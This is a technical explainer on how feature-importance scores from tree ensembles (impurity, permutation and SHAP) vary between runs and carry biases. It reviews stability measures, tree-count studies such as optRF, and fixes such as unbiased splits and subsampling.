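# Instability of feature-importance scores from tree ensembles, and feature selection as a remedy

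## Tree ensembles and the importance scores drawn from them

A tree ensemble is a predictive model that combines many decision trees. Each tree applies a sequence of yes-or-no tests (such as "is the patient over 50?") to the input variables, called features, and ends in a prediction. The ensemble's output is the average, sum or majority vote of its trees' predictions. Most tree ensembles in use are either random forests, which grow their trees independently, or gradient-boosted trees, which grow them one after another.

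Both are standard tools for tabular data, where rows are examples and columns are features. *Beyond IID* (2026) compares 11 models on 142 such datasets. Neural networks pretrained on large numbers of tables matched or beat the older methods on tables of up to 100,000 rows, but tree ensembles and conventional neural networks still dominated on larger tables and on tasks such as predicting for a hospital absent from the training data.

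Nobody can read the several hundred trees in an ensemble and see what drives its predictions. Analysts therefore rank the features by importance scores, with one number per feature. The most common scores are impurity importance, permutation importance and SHAP importance. All three can change for reasons unrelated to the subject under study. For example, training a random forest twice on the same table with different random seeds can produce two different rankings. These changes come partly from how the trees grow and partly from how each score is calculated.

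### How a tree picks its splits

Training a tree starts with all the examples in one group, or node. The algorithm tries many cuts, each defined by a feature and a threshold, and keeps the one that leaves the two groups least mixed. It then repeats the search inside each group until the groups are small or pure.

For two classes, the usual measure of mixing is the Gini impurity, 2·p₀·p₁, where p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the two classes in the node. In *A Random Forest Guided Tour*, Biau and Scornet (2015) interpret it as the probability of mislabelling a random example from the node by giving it the label of another random example from the same node. The impurity is 0 in a pure node and 0.5 in an evenly mixed one.

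Take a node with 5 ill and 5 healthy patients, so its impurity is 0.5. A cut on age sends 4 ill and 1 healthy patient to one side, and 1 ill and 4 healthy to the other. Each side has impurity 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 and holds half the patients, so the cut lowers the impurity by

0.5 − (5/10 × 0.32) − (5/10 × 0.32) = 0.18.

A competing cut on blood pressure that divides the patients 3/2 and 2/3 leaves a Gini impurity of 0.48 on each side, a decrease of only 0.02, so the algorithm splits on age. (Biau and Scornet omit the factor 2 from their splitting formula, which halves every decrease but doesn't change which split is chosen.) For a numeric outcome, the algorithm uses squared error around the node's average instead of Gini impurity.

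Only the feature chosen for a split gets credit at that node. If two features gave decreases of 0.180 and 0.179, the algorithm would split on the first, and the second would get no credit. Replacing a couple of training examples can easily reverse that choice. Much of the instability in importance scores comes from near-ties like this.

### Random forests and gradient boosting

A random forest deliberately adds randomness in two ways. In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) grew each tree on a bootstrap sample, made by drawing n times with replacement from a table of n examples, so some examples appear more than once and others not at all. A given example is left out with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, about 36.8% for large n. The left-out examples are the tree's out-of-bag data and can be used to test it. The algorithm also searches only a random subset of the features at each node. For classification,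 a common subset size is the square root of the number of features, so with 10,000 genes each node considers 100.

These steps make the trees differ, which helps the forest predict well. Breiman proved a bound on the forest's error that falls as the individual trees get more accurate and as their errors become less correlated. The same randomness also disturbs the importance scores.

Gradient boosting, which Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, set out as a general method, works in sequence. Porvatov, Dukhovny and Lange (2026), in *How Many Trees in a Random Forest?*, put the contrast in terms of what each tree fits: in a forest the original targets, in boosting the errors that the earlier trees left behind. Suppose the target for one example is 30 and the trees so far predict 20. The next tree fits the remaining 10 and comes up with 8. Boosting adds only a fraction of that,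 the learning rate. At a rate of 0.1 the prediction rises to 20.8, and the following tree works on the remaining 9.2. (That is the squared-error case; for other losses each tree fits the negative gradient of the loss, which plays the same part.)

Boosting does not need random steps. Breiman pointed out that the original version of Adaboost, an early boosting method, was deterministic. But current software lets users sample rows and columns at random for each tree, and many do. For example, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, gave each tree between a tenth and a half of the features. Random choices also have wider effects in boosting than in a forest, because an early split on one feature changes the errors that every later tree has to fit.

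### Impurity importance

Impurity importance credits each feature with the decreases its splits achieve. For a forest of M trees,

impurity importance of feature j = (1/M) × the sum, over all nodes in all trees that split on j, of (share of the tree's examples in the node) × (decrease in impurity at the node).

A split adds more to the total when its node holds a larger share of the tree's examples. If the split above is the first in its tree, it adds 0.18 to that tree's total for age. If it sits lower down, in a node holding 10 of the tree's 100 examples, it adds 0.018. This importance score is called Gini importance, mean decrease in impurity (MDI) or mean decrease Gini (MDG), and boosting software usually calls its version gain.

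The score takes almost no extra computation, since training has already produced every number in it. Smith, Biggs and colleagues (2024) note in *Out of (the) bag* that those numbers come from the same examples the algorithm used to choose the splits, and this is one source of the score's known biases.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance, or mean decrease in accuracy (MDA), starts from a different idea: if a feature matters, scrambling it should hurt. For each tree, the analyst measures the error on the out-of-bag data, shuffles the values of feature j among those examples, and measures the error again:

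permutation importance of feature j = (1/M) × the sum, over all trees, of (out-of-bag error with j shuffled − out-of-bag error with j intact).

Suppose a tree has a single test, "over 50 means ill", and four out-of-bag patients aged 30, 40, 60 and 70, of whom the older two are ill. The tree classifies all four correctly. The ages can be shuffled among the patients in 24 ways. In 4 of them, every patient stays on the correct side of 50, so the error does not change and the importance score is 0. In 16, one older and one younger patient change sides, so two predictions fail and the score is 0.5. In the other 4, all the predictions fail and the score is 1. The average over all 24 is 0.5, but an analyst who shuffles once may get 0, 0.5 or 1.

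Real out-of-bag sets are larger and a forest averages over hundreds of trees, so the swings are much smaller than that, though they do not vanish. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) gives averaging over all possible shuffles as the exact remedy for this part of the noise, but in practice analysts average over a limited number.

In his slightly different first version, Breiman collected the whole forest's out-of-bag votes with the feature shuffled and reported the percentage rise in the misclassification rate. When he predicted the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues, shuffling the votes on a single issue tripled the error. For boosted models, which may have no out-of-bag data, analysts shuffle the feature in a separate test set.

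### SHAP importance

SHAP values use the Shapley value from game theory to divide a single prediction among the features. A feature's SHAP value is the change in the expected prediction when that feature's value is revealed, averaged over every possible order of revealing the features. The SHAP values for one example add up to the difference between its prediction and the model's average prediction. A feature's SHAP importance is the average absolute size of its SHAP values over many examples.

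*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) uses a toy tree in which a patient's risk is 80 with both fever and cough and 0 otherwise. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average risk is 20, so a patient with both symptoms is 60 points above average. When fever is revealed first, the expected risk rises from 20 to 40, and cough then adds the other 40. When cough is revealed first, the amounts swap. Averaging the two orders gives each symptom a SHAP value of 30 for this patient. Averaging the absolute SHAP values over all four kinds of patient gives each symptom an importance of 20.

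Impurity importance gives fever and cough different scores on this tree, although they play identical roles in its predictions. The top split, on fever, lowers the squared error by 400 per patient, and the split on cough beneath it lowers it by 800. At the top node, splitting on either symptom would reduce the error equally. If the tree had split on cough first, its predictions would be the same, but the two importance scores would be swapped.

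The SHAP scores stay equal in both versions. This is guaranteed only for trees that make the same predictions from the same features. If retraining makes the model rely less on one feature and more on another, their SHAP importance changes too.

### Where chance enters

Earlier methods estimated SHAP values for large models by sampling the orders in which features are revealed, which added noise. The algorithm in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) computes them exactly for tree ensembles in a practical amount of time. For a fixed model and set of examples, exact SHAP importance and impurity importance are both deterministic, so all their variation between seeds comes from training.

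| Score | Random steps in a random forest | Random steps in gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|
| Impurity importance | bootstrap samples, feature subsets | row and column sampling, if switched on |
| Permutation importance | bootstrap samples, feature subsets, the shuffle | row and column sampling, if switched on, and the shuffle |
| SHAP importance (exact) | bootstrap samples, feature subsets | row and column sampling, if switched on |

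Wang, Yang and Luo (2016), in *An experimental study of the intrinsic stability of random forest variable importance measures*, studied the impurity and permutation scores of random forests because earlier work had mostly attributed unstable rankings to changes in the data or the settings. They held both constant, and the rankings still changed.

This kind of change, which comes from retraining with the same data and settings but a different seed, is called retraining variation. Adding trees to a forest reduces it. Porvatov and colleagues state that, with the data fixed, the variance of a forest's predictions shrinks in proportion to one over the number of trees, and that importance scores generally need substantially more trees than predictions do to stabilize. When several features are nearly identical, the choice among them at a node is close to random, and each such choice affects the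 scores but hardly changes the predictions.

Adding trees does not remove sampling variation, which is the change in the scores when the training examples change. Even a forest of a million trees is grown on one particular table, and a new set of patients would give different near-ties between features and different winners.

### What people do with the order

Biomedical researchers use importance rankings to look for biomarkers and choose genes for further study. Because laboratory tests cost money, a team might follow up only the top 20 of 10,000 genes. If a gene ranks 17th under one random seed and 26th under another, whether it gets studied depends on the seed. Automatic feature selection also uses these rankings. The software removes the lowest-ranked features and trains again, so an unstable ranking at one step affects which features remain at the next.

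Credit is the other standard example. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, consider a rejected loan applicant who wants to know why the bank turned them down and what to change. The relevant ranking here is that of the SHAP values for one person. If two equally accurate versions of the bank's model rank different features at the top, the reason and advice the applicant gets depend on which version the bank happened to deploy. Caraker and colleagues add regulatory audits to the list of uses.

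### Explaining a model and explaining the world

An applicant needs to know what the model uses, whereas a biologist wants to know what matters in the world and cares about the model only as a means to that. Chen and colleagues tested how far these aims diverge. SHAP values come in two versions, which fill in unknown features differently. The interventional version ignores correlations between the known and unknown features, and gives zero to any feature the model never uses. The observational version accounts for those correlations, so it can give credit to an unused feature that is correlated with a used one.

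In a lending example, Chen and colleagues trained a model of loan default, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and replaced up to ten of them, in order, with their average values. The predicted risk of default fell far more with the interventional ranking than with the observational one. In a biology example, they used real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise. The observational ranking recovered more of those 40 genes. Both models were linear, but the reason for the second result also applies to trees. A model that picks one gene from a correlated group can predict well and still be a poor guide to which genes matter.

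In Breiman's diabetes data, too, a feature that was important to the full forest added little once a related feature was included. Permutation importance ranked feature 2 first, then 8, then 6. A forest trained on feature 2 alone had an error of 29.7%. Adding feature 8 lowered the error only to 29.4%, because feature 8 largely repeats feature 2. Adding the lower-ranked feature 6 instead lowered it to 26.4%.

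*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) sorts such cases by what it means for a feature not to matter. The model's output might never change with the feature, the feature might carry no information about the outcome beyond the other features, removing it might not reduce accuracy, or intervening on it in the real world might not change the outcome. These four conditions are equivalent only under particular assumptions. For example, a gene that is associated with a disease but does not cause it may meet only the fourth.

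A feature ranking can change between runs because the importance measurement is noisy or because the model is different. When the model is fixed, the shuffle in permutation importance adds only measurement noise, and repeating it is the right response. New bootstrap samples and feature subsets produce a different model. Two forests that rank the genes differently may both have accurate scores, each for its own forest, but it is a mistake to present either ranking as a fact about the disease. Steadier scores alone would not justify that claim, because, as Raskutti and colleagues point out, an importance result can be perfectly stable and still be an answer to the wrong question.

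## How stability is measured, and how much chance alone changes the scores

Two runs can give similar importance scores but rank or select features differently. Suppose a random forest gives features A to E the scores 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and retraining it with another seed gives them 10, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The scores look fairly stable, with an ordinary (Pearson) correlation of 0.8, because A scores much higher than the other features in both runs. But the order below A has reversed, and whether the selected set changes depends on how many features the analyst keeps. The top five are the same in both runs, but the top two are A and B in the first and A and E in the second.

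Researchers therefore separately measure the stability of the scores, the order of the features (rank stability) and the selected set (subset stability). Hamer and Dupont (2021) make the same division in *An Importance Weighted Feature Selection Stability Measure* and point out that each kind of output needs its own measures.

A stability figure also means little unless the reader knows what changed between the runs. Researchers may reshuffle a feature's values in the same forest, retrain with a new seed, change the training examples, or change a setting such as the number of trees. Changing the examples requires growing a new forest with new random draws, so the results of an experiment on sampling variation also include some retraining variation unless the forests are very large.

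### Measures for scores, order and sets

A correlation is enough to compare the scores from two runs. For ten runs, a common choice is the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is the share of the variance in the scores that comes from differences between features rather than between runs. It is 1 when every feature gets the same score every time and close to 0 when the runs have nothing in common. For a single feature, analysts often report the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of its score across runs divided by the mean. Relative measures like this one can be misleading when scores are near zero. The permutation score of a useless feature varies around zero, so a tiny absolute change can be a very large relative change.

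For order, the usual measure is the Spearman correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. It equals 1 for identical orders, averages 0 for unrelated ones and falls to −1 for exact reversal. For sets, the simplest measure is the Jaccard index, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

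J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If two top-five lists contain the same genes in reverse order, the rank differences are 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4. Their squares add up to 40, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 240/120 = −1. The Jaccard index is 5/5 = 1 because it ignores order. The reversal is a serious problem for a laboratory that can afford to test only the top gene, but not for one that will test all five.

The Spearman formula requires both lists to contain the same features. If analysts rank all 10,000 genes when only twenty matter, the correlation mainly reflects the order of the irrelevant genes, which is mostly noise. If they compare only the top of each ranking, the two lists may contain different genes, and they have to decide what rank to give a gene that is missing from one list.

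The Jaccard index has a different weakness, which is that large sets overlap by luck. The Kuncheva index subtracts the luck. For two sets of k features chosen from p, with r features in common,

KI = (r − k²/p) / (k − k²/p).

The term k²/p is the average overlap between two random sets. Suppose two runs each select 20 features and share 10 of them, so that J = 10/30 = 0.33. With 10,000 features to choose from, the overlap expected by chance is 0.04 features and the Kuncheva index is 0.50. With only 40, the overlap expected by chance is 10 features and the index is 0.

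The formula assumes that both sets have the same size, which fails when the cutoff is a minimum score. Hamer and Dupont use a more general index, due to Nogueira and colleagues, that works from how often each feature is selected:

stability = 1 − (average of s² over all features) / ((k̄/p)(1 − k̄/p)),

where k̄ is the average number of features selected and s² is the sample variance of a feature's selection across runs, counting 1 for selected and 0 for not. Suppose three runs on ten features select {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3, 4}. Features 3 and 4 each have a variance of 1/3 and the others have none, so the average is 0.067. With k̄ = 3 the denominator is 0.21, and the stability is 0.68. When every run selects the same number of features, this index equals the Kuncheva index averaged over all pairs of runs.

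Nogueira and colleagues compared 15 stability measures. Hamer and Dupont note that, with so many available, researchers may report whichever one makes their own method look most stable.

A method that ignores the data can also get a perfect result on every measure above. For example, a program that always ranks the features alphabetically has a Spearman correlation of 1 between runs, and its top twenty never change. Hamer and Dupont conclude that stability is a sensible goal only together with predictive accuracy. Real scores can have a milder form of the same problem, since part of their stability may come from a systematic bias towards certain features.

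### What more trees can fix

A random forest's importance score is an average over M trees, whose random steps are independent of one another once the data are fixed. The variance of an average of M independent draws is the variance of one draw divided by M. If v is the variance of the feature's score from tree to tree, then

retraining variance of the forest's score = v / M.

The standard deviation falls with the square root of M, so cutting the wobble to a tenth takes 100 times as many trees.

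As M grows, the score settles on a limit, the value that an infinite forest would give on this particular table. A different sample of patients has a different limit. Taking both sources together,

total variance of the score = (average v) / M + variance of the limit from one sample to another.

The second term is sampling variation, and it does not contain M.

Here is an invented example of how this affects a ranking. Suppose the limits for two genes are 0.012 and 0.010, and each gene's score has a standard deviation of 0.05 from tree to tree. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, two forests of 500 trees will disagree about which gene ranks higher 39% of the time. This percentage is the flip rate, the share of pairs of runs in which two features swap order. It falls to about 4% with 5,000 trees and to practically zero with 50,000. Now suppose that each limit also varies between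 samples of patients, with a standard deviation of 0.003. Two research groups with different patients would then disagree about 43% of the time, even if both grew infinite forests.

None of this carries over to gradient boosting, where the trees are not independent draws and adding more of them changes the model instead of averaging out its noise. (Averaging the scores of many separately trained boosted models is the nearest equivalent.)

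Practitioners knew early on that stable importance scores need many trees. Porvatov and colleagues quote a rule of thumb from Breiman and Cutler, who sometimes ran "out to 5000 trees" when they had many variables and wanted stable importances. The rule includes no way to check whether 5,000 trees are enough.

### Changing only the shuffle

The smallest change between runs is to reshuffle the feature values while keeping the same trained forest and test data. Man and Chan (2020), in *The best way to select features?*, measured how this affects permutation importance. They used two artificial datasets, each with 1,000 examples and 40 features (20 of them pure noise), and two public datasets, on breast cancer and Boston house prices. To calculate their instability index, they took the variance of each top feature's rank across runs, averaged these variances and took the square root, so the index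 is in rank positions. They varied the number of shuffles averaged per score from 1 to 1,000 and repeated each experiment ten times.

The index fell as the number of shuffles rose, but it reached zero only on the housing data, which has just 13 features. Man and Chan concluded that the rankings do not converge to a unique order, but that is probably too strong. With the forest and the test data fixed, each feature's average loss over all possible shuffles is a fixed number, so the order must settle with enough shuffles unless two features tie exactly. Uninformative features have averages very close together, and 1,000 shuffles may be too few to separate them.

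This matters little in practice. The curves had nearly flattened by 100 shuffles, and more shuffles brought no consistent gain in the accuracy of models built on the selected features. The scikit-learn library uses five shuffles by default, but reshuffling takes little compute with a single trained forest, so there is little reason to stop at five.

### Changing only the seed

Wang and colleagues trained ten forests on each of 19 datasets, keeping the data and settings the same for all ten. The dataset with the fewest features, on yeast, had 8 features and 1,484 examples. The ten datasets with the most features, nearly all on gene expression in cancer, had 2,308 to 12,600 features and only 50 to 203 examples. For each dataset, they compared all 45 pairs of forests, using at most the top 100 features of each ranking. They averaged the Jaccard and Kuncheva indices over every depth of the list,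 starting with the top feature alone, then the top two, and so on.

The experiments used forests of 50 to 50,000 trees. Stability rose with the number of trees, but even at 50,000 agreement was still imperfect on most datasets. The number of features considered at each split made little difference. In the main comparison, which used 20,000 trees, the yeast ranking was identical in all ten runs for both impurity and permutation importance. On the ten wide datasets, the averaged Jaccard index was between 0.73 and 0.91, and the Kuncheva index between 0.84 and 0.95. Stability fell as the number of features per example rose. Across the 19 datasets, the rank correlation between that ratio and the Jaccard index was −0.77 for permutation importance and −0.85 for impurity importance.

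Wang and colleagues also report Spearman correlations, and on the same ten datasets these are between 0.01 and 0.14, which would mean that the order was close to random. Both results cannot be right if they describe the same order:

- If a second run put the same 100 features in random order, the Spearman correlation would be about 0, the averaged Jaccard index about 0.39 and the Kuncheva index about 0.
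- A Spearman correlation near 0 does not require a random order, so one can try to build an order that keeps the overlap high. Leave the top 10 features in place and exchange the next 14 with the bottom 14, in mirror order. The Spearman correlation is then 0.02, but the averaged Jaccard index reaches only 0.63.
- No feature can move more than 99 places, so a low Spearman correlation requires a certain minimum of total movement, and every place moved costs overlap at some depth. Even for a Spearman correlation of 0.14, this limits the averaged Jaccard index to about 0.85. Three of the ten datasets exceed that for both scores.

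The argument assumes that both lists hold the same 100 features. They need not, and Wang and colleagues do not explain how their Spearman formula treats a feature that appears in only one list. The calculation may also have correlated the column numbers of the features at each position instead of their ranks, which would give values near 0 as soon as neighbours swap places. That is a guess. The two overlap indices, on the other hand, are consistent with each other, so they are the better guide. A Jaccard index of 0.74 corresponds to lists that share about 85% of their features. (One more reason for caution is that the rows for the mushroom and soybean datasets are identical to four decimals, for both scores, which looks like a copying error.)

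On that reading, changing only the random seed replaced roughly one in twenty to one in seven of the features in the top lists, with 20,000 trees, far more than most analysts use.

### How many trees are enough

Lange, Gültas and colleagues (2025), in *optRF*, measured stability at the usual default of 500 trees. They used 45 public genomic datasets on crops and chickens, all with more features (genetic markers) than examples. On each dataset they trained ten forests with the same settings and computed the intraclass correlation of the importance scores. They also selected the top 5% of features in each run and measured the agreement between these selections with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance. When the selected sets are the same size, Fleiss' kappa equals the average Kuncheva index.

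With 500 trees, the average stability was 0.95 for the predictions, 0.38 for the importance scores and 0.25 for the selected sets. An analyst who checked only that the predictions were reproducible would have seen nothing wrong. The smallest and largest datasets by number of features show the range:

| Dataset | Trees | Stability of scores | Stability of the top 5% | Selected features chosen in all ten runs |
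|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize yield (264 examples, 1,134 features) | 500 | 0.612 | 0.492 | 14% |
| Maize yield | 17,000 | 0.983 | 0.918 | 73.7% |
| Chicken egg weight (1,063 examples, 139,101 features) | 500 | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0% |
| Chicken egg weight | 137,000 | 0.845 | 0.482 | 19.3% |

At 500 trees the chicken ranking is essentially noise. That is unsurprising when each forest has 500 trees to spread over 139,101 features.

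The larger numbers of trees in the table are recommendations from the software that Lange and colleagues built, also called optRF. It measures stability at 250 to 2,000 trees and fits the curve

stability = 1 / (1 + (a/M)^b),

where a is the number of trees at which stability reaches 0.5 and b sets the steepness. It then extrapolates to larger forests.

Lange and colleagues chose this curve because it is a standard shape in the natural sciences, but with b = 1 it also follows from the variance due to retraining shrinking as one over the number of trees. The intraclass correlation is the variance between features divided by the sum of that variance and v/M, which rearranges to the curve above. One measurement should therefore be enough to predict the rest. For maize, a stability of 0.612 at 500 trees gives a = 317, which predicts 0.982 at 17,000 trees, against a measured 0.983. For chickens,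 0.018 at 500 trees gives a of about 27,000, which predicts 0.83 at 137,000 trees, against a measured 0.845. This agreement is good evidence that retraining variance in real forests does shrink as one over the number of trees.

The software recommends the number of trees beyond which one more tree adds a millionth or less to the stability. Lange and colleagues call this threshold arbitrary and let users change it. The threshold equalises the gain per extra tree across datasets, but not the stability, so the hardest datasets get the least reliable rankings. With the recommended 137,000 trees, fewer than one in five of the selected chicken markers appeared in all ten runs.

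Lange and colleagues found no simple rule that could replace the measurement. Two wheat datasets had the same 11,089 markers and the same outcome, yield, but the one with 61 examples needed 75,000 trees and the one with 759 needed 9,000. Two other datasets had the same markers and 500 plants, but predicting a fungal infection took 18,000 trees and predicting yield took 53,000. An older recommendation, to start with ten trees per feature, worked well on average, with a score stability of 0.97, but gave 0.85 on one barley dataset.

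Stable importance scores are easier to get than a stable set of selected features. The optRF software tutorial *Optimising random forest for variable selection* uses the example of wheat yield in 250 plants with 5,000 markers. Permutation scores from two seeds had a correlation of only 0.27 with 500 trees and 0.96 with 40,000. The tutorial then selects the 39 markers whose scores are clearly separated from the bulk, and retrains with 42,000 trees. The selections from two seeds shared 36 of the 39 markers, a Jaccard index of 0.86 and a Kuncheva index of 0.92.

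According to the fitted curve, raising the stability of the selected set from 0.95 to 0.99 takes almost ten times the computing time, and going from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the time by another 20. The markers whose selection still varies have scores almost exactly at the cutoff, and telling two nearly equal averages apart takes a great many trees.

### Seeds in small biomedical datasets

In *Stabilizing Machine Learning for Reproducible and Explainable Results*, Vos, van Eijk and colleagues (2024) began by re-running, with different random seeds, published code that predicts remission in schizophrenia from the data of five drug trials. The overall balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two classes) fell only from 0.737 to 0.735, but the results for some patient groups changed substantially.

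They then trained random forests on small public datasets with two seeds, 42 and 43, and compared the top features. The results were mixed:

- On breast cancer data (683 examples), training on 80% of the examples put cell size first with either seed, but the next four places differed. Under ten-fold cross-validation, which trains on nine tenths of the data at a time and rotates the tenth left out, a different feature, bare nuclei, came first with either seed.
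- On diabetes data (351 examples), the two seeds gave the same ranking with the 80% split and clearly different ones under cross-validation.
- On Alzheimer's data (48 people, 14 of them patients), they kept the seed and changed only the validation scheme. One feature stayed in first place and the other four of the top five were all different.

As in the larger experiments, first place was more stable than the places below it. But this is weak evidence, because two seeds give only one pair of rankings per dataset, enough to show that the order can change but not how often it does. Changing the validation scheme also changes the training data. With 48 people, an 80% split trains on about 38, and a different 38 could easily produce a different list. The Alzheimer's result is therefore better read as sampling variation than as a peculiarity of cross-validation. Vos and colleagues propose retraining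 up to 400 times per subject and combining the rankings, which is a form of averaging over models.

### Changing the data

Most older work on stability altered the training examples, and Wang and colleagues summarise a disagreement in its results. Calle and Urrea (2011) used bladder cancer recurrence data with 723 features, which they treated as independent. They left out 10% of the patients at a time, ranked the features again and measured the percentage overlap with the ranking from the full data. They found that impurity rankings were robust and permutation rankings were completely unstable. Nicodemus (2011) also compared the full data with 90% subsamples, using a hundred of them, but found impurity importance less stable than permutation importance.

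The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their conflicting results, so neither result settles which score is more stable in general. Calle and Urrea used one real dataset. Nicodemus generated artificial ones and varied, among other things, how often each category of a feature occurred, which can affect the two scores very differently. One study measured stability by overlap and the other by a correlation coefficient, and these can give opposite results for the same pair of rankings, as the reversed top-five lists show. In a dataset full of weak features, permutation scores cluster around zero and their order is mostly noise, while impurity scores can keep a steady order for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

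Wang and colleagues' results support that view. On Madelon, an artificial dataset with 500 features, the average Jaccard index between seeds was 0.92 for impurity importance and 0.73 for permutation importance. On the lung cancer data, permutation importance was slightly more stable, at 0.78 compared with 0.75. They found neither measure more stable overall.

They also separated the two sources of variation, which the 2011 experiments did not. They made ten training sets, each leaving out a different tenth of the data, and compared the rankings between sets. They then trained ten forests with different seeds on each set and compared those rankings. Agreement was generally higher when only the seed changed, as expected, since the first comparison contains both sources. The gap varied in size and almost vanished on the mushroom data, which has 8,124 examples, so nearly all of the instability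 there came from the forest's own randomness and more trees would have removed it.

Leaving out a different tenth of the data each time is a weak test of stability, however, because any two of the training sets share eight ninths of their examples. A laboratory that recruits its own patients shares none of these examples, so it should expect its ranking to differ more than the rankings in these experiments do.

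How much sampling variation there is depends heavily on the number of examples. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks*, audited seven public datasets for predicting how students will do, and for three of them they tracked the impurity importance of random forests over 100 random splits, each training on 80% of the students:

| Dataset | Students | Top feature's score (mean ± SD) | Coefficient of variation, top ten features |
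|---|---|---|---|
| Online university courses | 32,593 | 0.512 ± 0.006 | 0.01 to 0.10 |
| Portuguese school grades | 649 | 0.193 ± 0.015 | 0.08 to 0.20 |
| University course grades | 145 | 0.131 ± 0.028 | 0.18 to 0.41 |

In the largest dataset, the number of assessments ranked first with 0.512 and the average assessment score second with 0.137, a gap of more than thirty standard deviations that no resampling of this kind will reverse. In the smallest dataset, previous grade average ranked first with 0.131, followed by sex with 0.073 ± 0.030 and type of scholarship with 0.064 ± 0.016. The 0.009 gap between second and third place is less than a third of the standard deviation of the score for sex, so the order of those two features is close to random from one split to the next.

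Even with 32,593 students, the order of the features ranked seventh to tenth in the online-course data probably changes between splits, because they all scored between 0.005 and 0.007 with standard deviations of about 0.001. The same is probably true of four features in the Portuguese data, which scored between 0.034 and 0.036 with standard deviations of 0.004 to 0.007. Ma and Zhang report how much the scores vary but not how much the ranks vary, and a coefficient of variation does not measure how close a feature's score is to those of its neighbours. The three datasets also differ in more than size, so the table is consistent with the idea that small samples cause instability but does not prove it.

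Ma and Zhang also compared the forest's ranking with a ranking by coefficient size in a linear model. Over the linear model's top ten features, the average Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.82 on the online-course data and about 0.5 on each of the small datasets. On small samples, the ranking therefore depends on the choice of model as well as on the choice of training examples.

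*Moral Distress, Moral Resilience, and Organizational Factors in Predicting Consideration of Leaving*, a study of nurses on infectious isolation wards, fitted its models 25 times on different parts of the data. The first split of a single decision tree fell on harm to patients' interests in 13 fits and on coping with moral adversity in the other 12. In the random forest, shuffling the coping score lowered the AUC (the chance that the model ranks a random nurse who is considering leaving above one who is not) by an average of 0.037, with a standard deviation of 0.019. Shuffling the score for harm to patients lowered it by 0.021, with a standard deviation of 0.015. For every feature ranked third or lower, the standard deviation was at least as large as the mean. These results support the claim that the top two features matter more than the rest, but not any particular order among the others.

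## Systematic errors in impurity and permutation scores

Growing more trees and averaging more shuffles makes an importance score less noisy but can still leave bias, the error that remains however many runs the analyst averages. A pure-noise feature should score zero on average, so if it averages 0.04 over a thousand retrained forests, the bias is 0.04.

The size of the bias depends on choices such as tree depth, how each tree's examples are drawn and how features are coded. Two teams with the same data can therefore get different rankings that averaging will not reconcile. A constant bias would not hurt stability, because it would produce the same wrong ranking every time.

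The impurity decreases in a tree add up to the impurity of the first node minus the impurity left in the final groups, weighted by group size. With equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, the first node has an impurity of 0.5. If the tree grows until every final group is pure, the features' scores must add up to 0.5, even if illness was assigned at random. Stopping earlier leaves some impurity in the final groups, which lowers the total score that noise can receive.

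### Features with many possible splits

Features with many possible splits get more undeserved importance. A feature with two categories allows one split, while four unordered categories allow 7, ten allow 511 and twenty allow 524,287. The algorithm keeps the best split it finds, so a feature with more possible splits is more likely to score well by chance.

In a node with two ill and two healthy patients, a random yes-or-no feature separates the ill from the healthy perfectly one time in eight. A random patient number does so one time in three, because a cut in the middle works whenever the ill patients have the two lowest or the two highest numbers. If the analyst codes the same number as a category, it always separates them, because the tree can group categories in any way.

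*Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007) tested impurity importance on simulated datasets of 120 examples with five features, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. When no feature was related to the outcome, the average impurity importance over 1,000 datasets was clearly higher for the continuous feature and for those with many categories. In a second version, the chance of a positive outcome was 30% in one category of the two-category feature and 70% in the other. Impurity importance still failed to identify this feature as important, and the feature's average score was only slightly higher than when it was unrelated to the outcome.

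Permutation importance did better on average, with scores close to zero for useless features. But the scores of features with many categories varied much more from one dataset to the next. The trees split on these features more often and nearer the top, so shuffling them affects more predictions, for better or worse. In a single run, a useless feature with 20 categories could outrank the real one. The table gives the share of runs in which permutation importance put the real feature first:

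| Chance of a positive outcome in the two categories | Standard forest, bootstrap samples | Unbiased splits, subsamples |
|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 19% | 37% |
| 40% and 60% | 41% | 73% |
| 35% and 65% | 70% | 94% |
| 30% and 70% | 93% | 99% |

Picking one of the five features at random would succeed 20% of the time, so the standard forest was no better than guessing when the effect was weakest.

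The right-hand column follows two recommendations from Strobl and colleagues. The first is to use trees that choose a feature before looking for a split. These trees test each feature for association with the outcome, using a p-value that allows for the number of categories, and then find the best split on the feature with the smallest p-value. The second is to train each tree on a subsample drawn without replacement (they used 63.2% of the examples) instead of a bootstrap sample.

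Bootstrap samples create associations that are not in the data, and these look stronger for features with many categories. For a useless feature and a two-class outcome, the chi-squared statistic, a standard measure of association, averages 1 if the feature has 2 categories and 19 if it has 20. In a bootstrap sample it averages about twice as much, because redrawing the examples adds as much random deviation as drawing them did in the first place. With 2 categories, a value of 2 is unremarkable (p = 0.16), but with 20 categories, a value of 38 looks like strong evidence of an association (p = 0.006). A larger dataset does not help, since the doubling happens at any sample size.

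The main drawback of the recommended forest is that it is slower. On 876 sites in plant RNA with 43 features, it took 4.82 seconds, compared with 0.18 seconds for a standard forest on subsamples. Its error was slightly lower, at 27.9% compared with 29.0% for the standard forest with bootstrap samples. Analysts do not need the correction to get a fair ranking if their features are all continuous, as in most gene-expression studies, or all have the same number of categories.

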